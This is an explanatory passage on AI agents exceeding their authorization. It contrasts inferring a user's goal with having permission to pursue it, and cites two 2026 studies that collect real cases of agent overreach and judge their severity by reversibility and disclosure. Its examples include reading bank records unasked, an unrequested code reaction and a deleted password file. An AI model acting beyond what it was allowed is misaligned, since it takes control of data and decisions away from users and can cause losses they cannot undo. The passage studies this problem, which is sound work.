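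In the bank example, the agent may be right that the user wants an accurate budget and that her bank records would help. But she may also want to decide who reads them, so inferring her goal doesn't give the agent permission to pursue it in whatever way works.

We could treat permission as one more preference for the agent to estimate, and have it weigh the risk of a mistake against the inconvenience of asking, as with the two Sams. But an overeager agent may well overestimate the chance that she wouldn't mind, so a firm rule against opening bank records without permission, which doesn't depend on that estimate, is safer. A similar rule for every action would make assistants much less useful, though. For example, it would have stopped CLIPS from fetching the second red key that the player needed but hadn't mentioned.

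*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws on 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Most kinds of pressure it identifies are ordinary features of delegated work and involve no attacker. Some overreach does no direct harm, as when an agent adds a reaction to its own proposed code change.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets out criteria for judging how serious an overreach is, including how ambiguous the request was, whether the action is reversible, what a reasonable user would expect and whether the agent told the user what it had done. Telling the user and explaining how to undo the change counts in the agent's favour only if the action is reversible. If an agent says it tidied an extra file, the user can restore the old version, but if it deleted the only copy of her passwords, she can't recover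 them even if it tells her.
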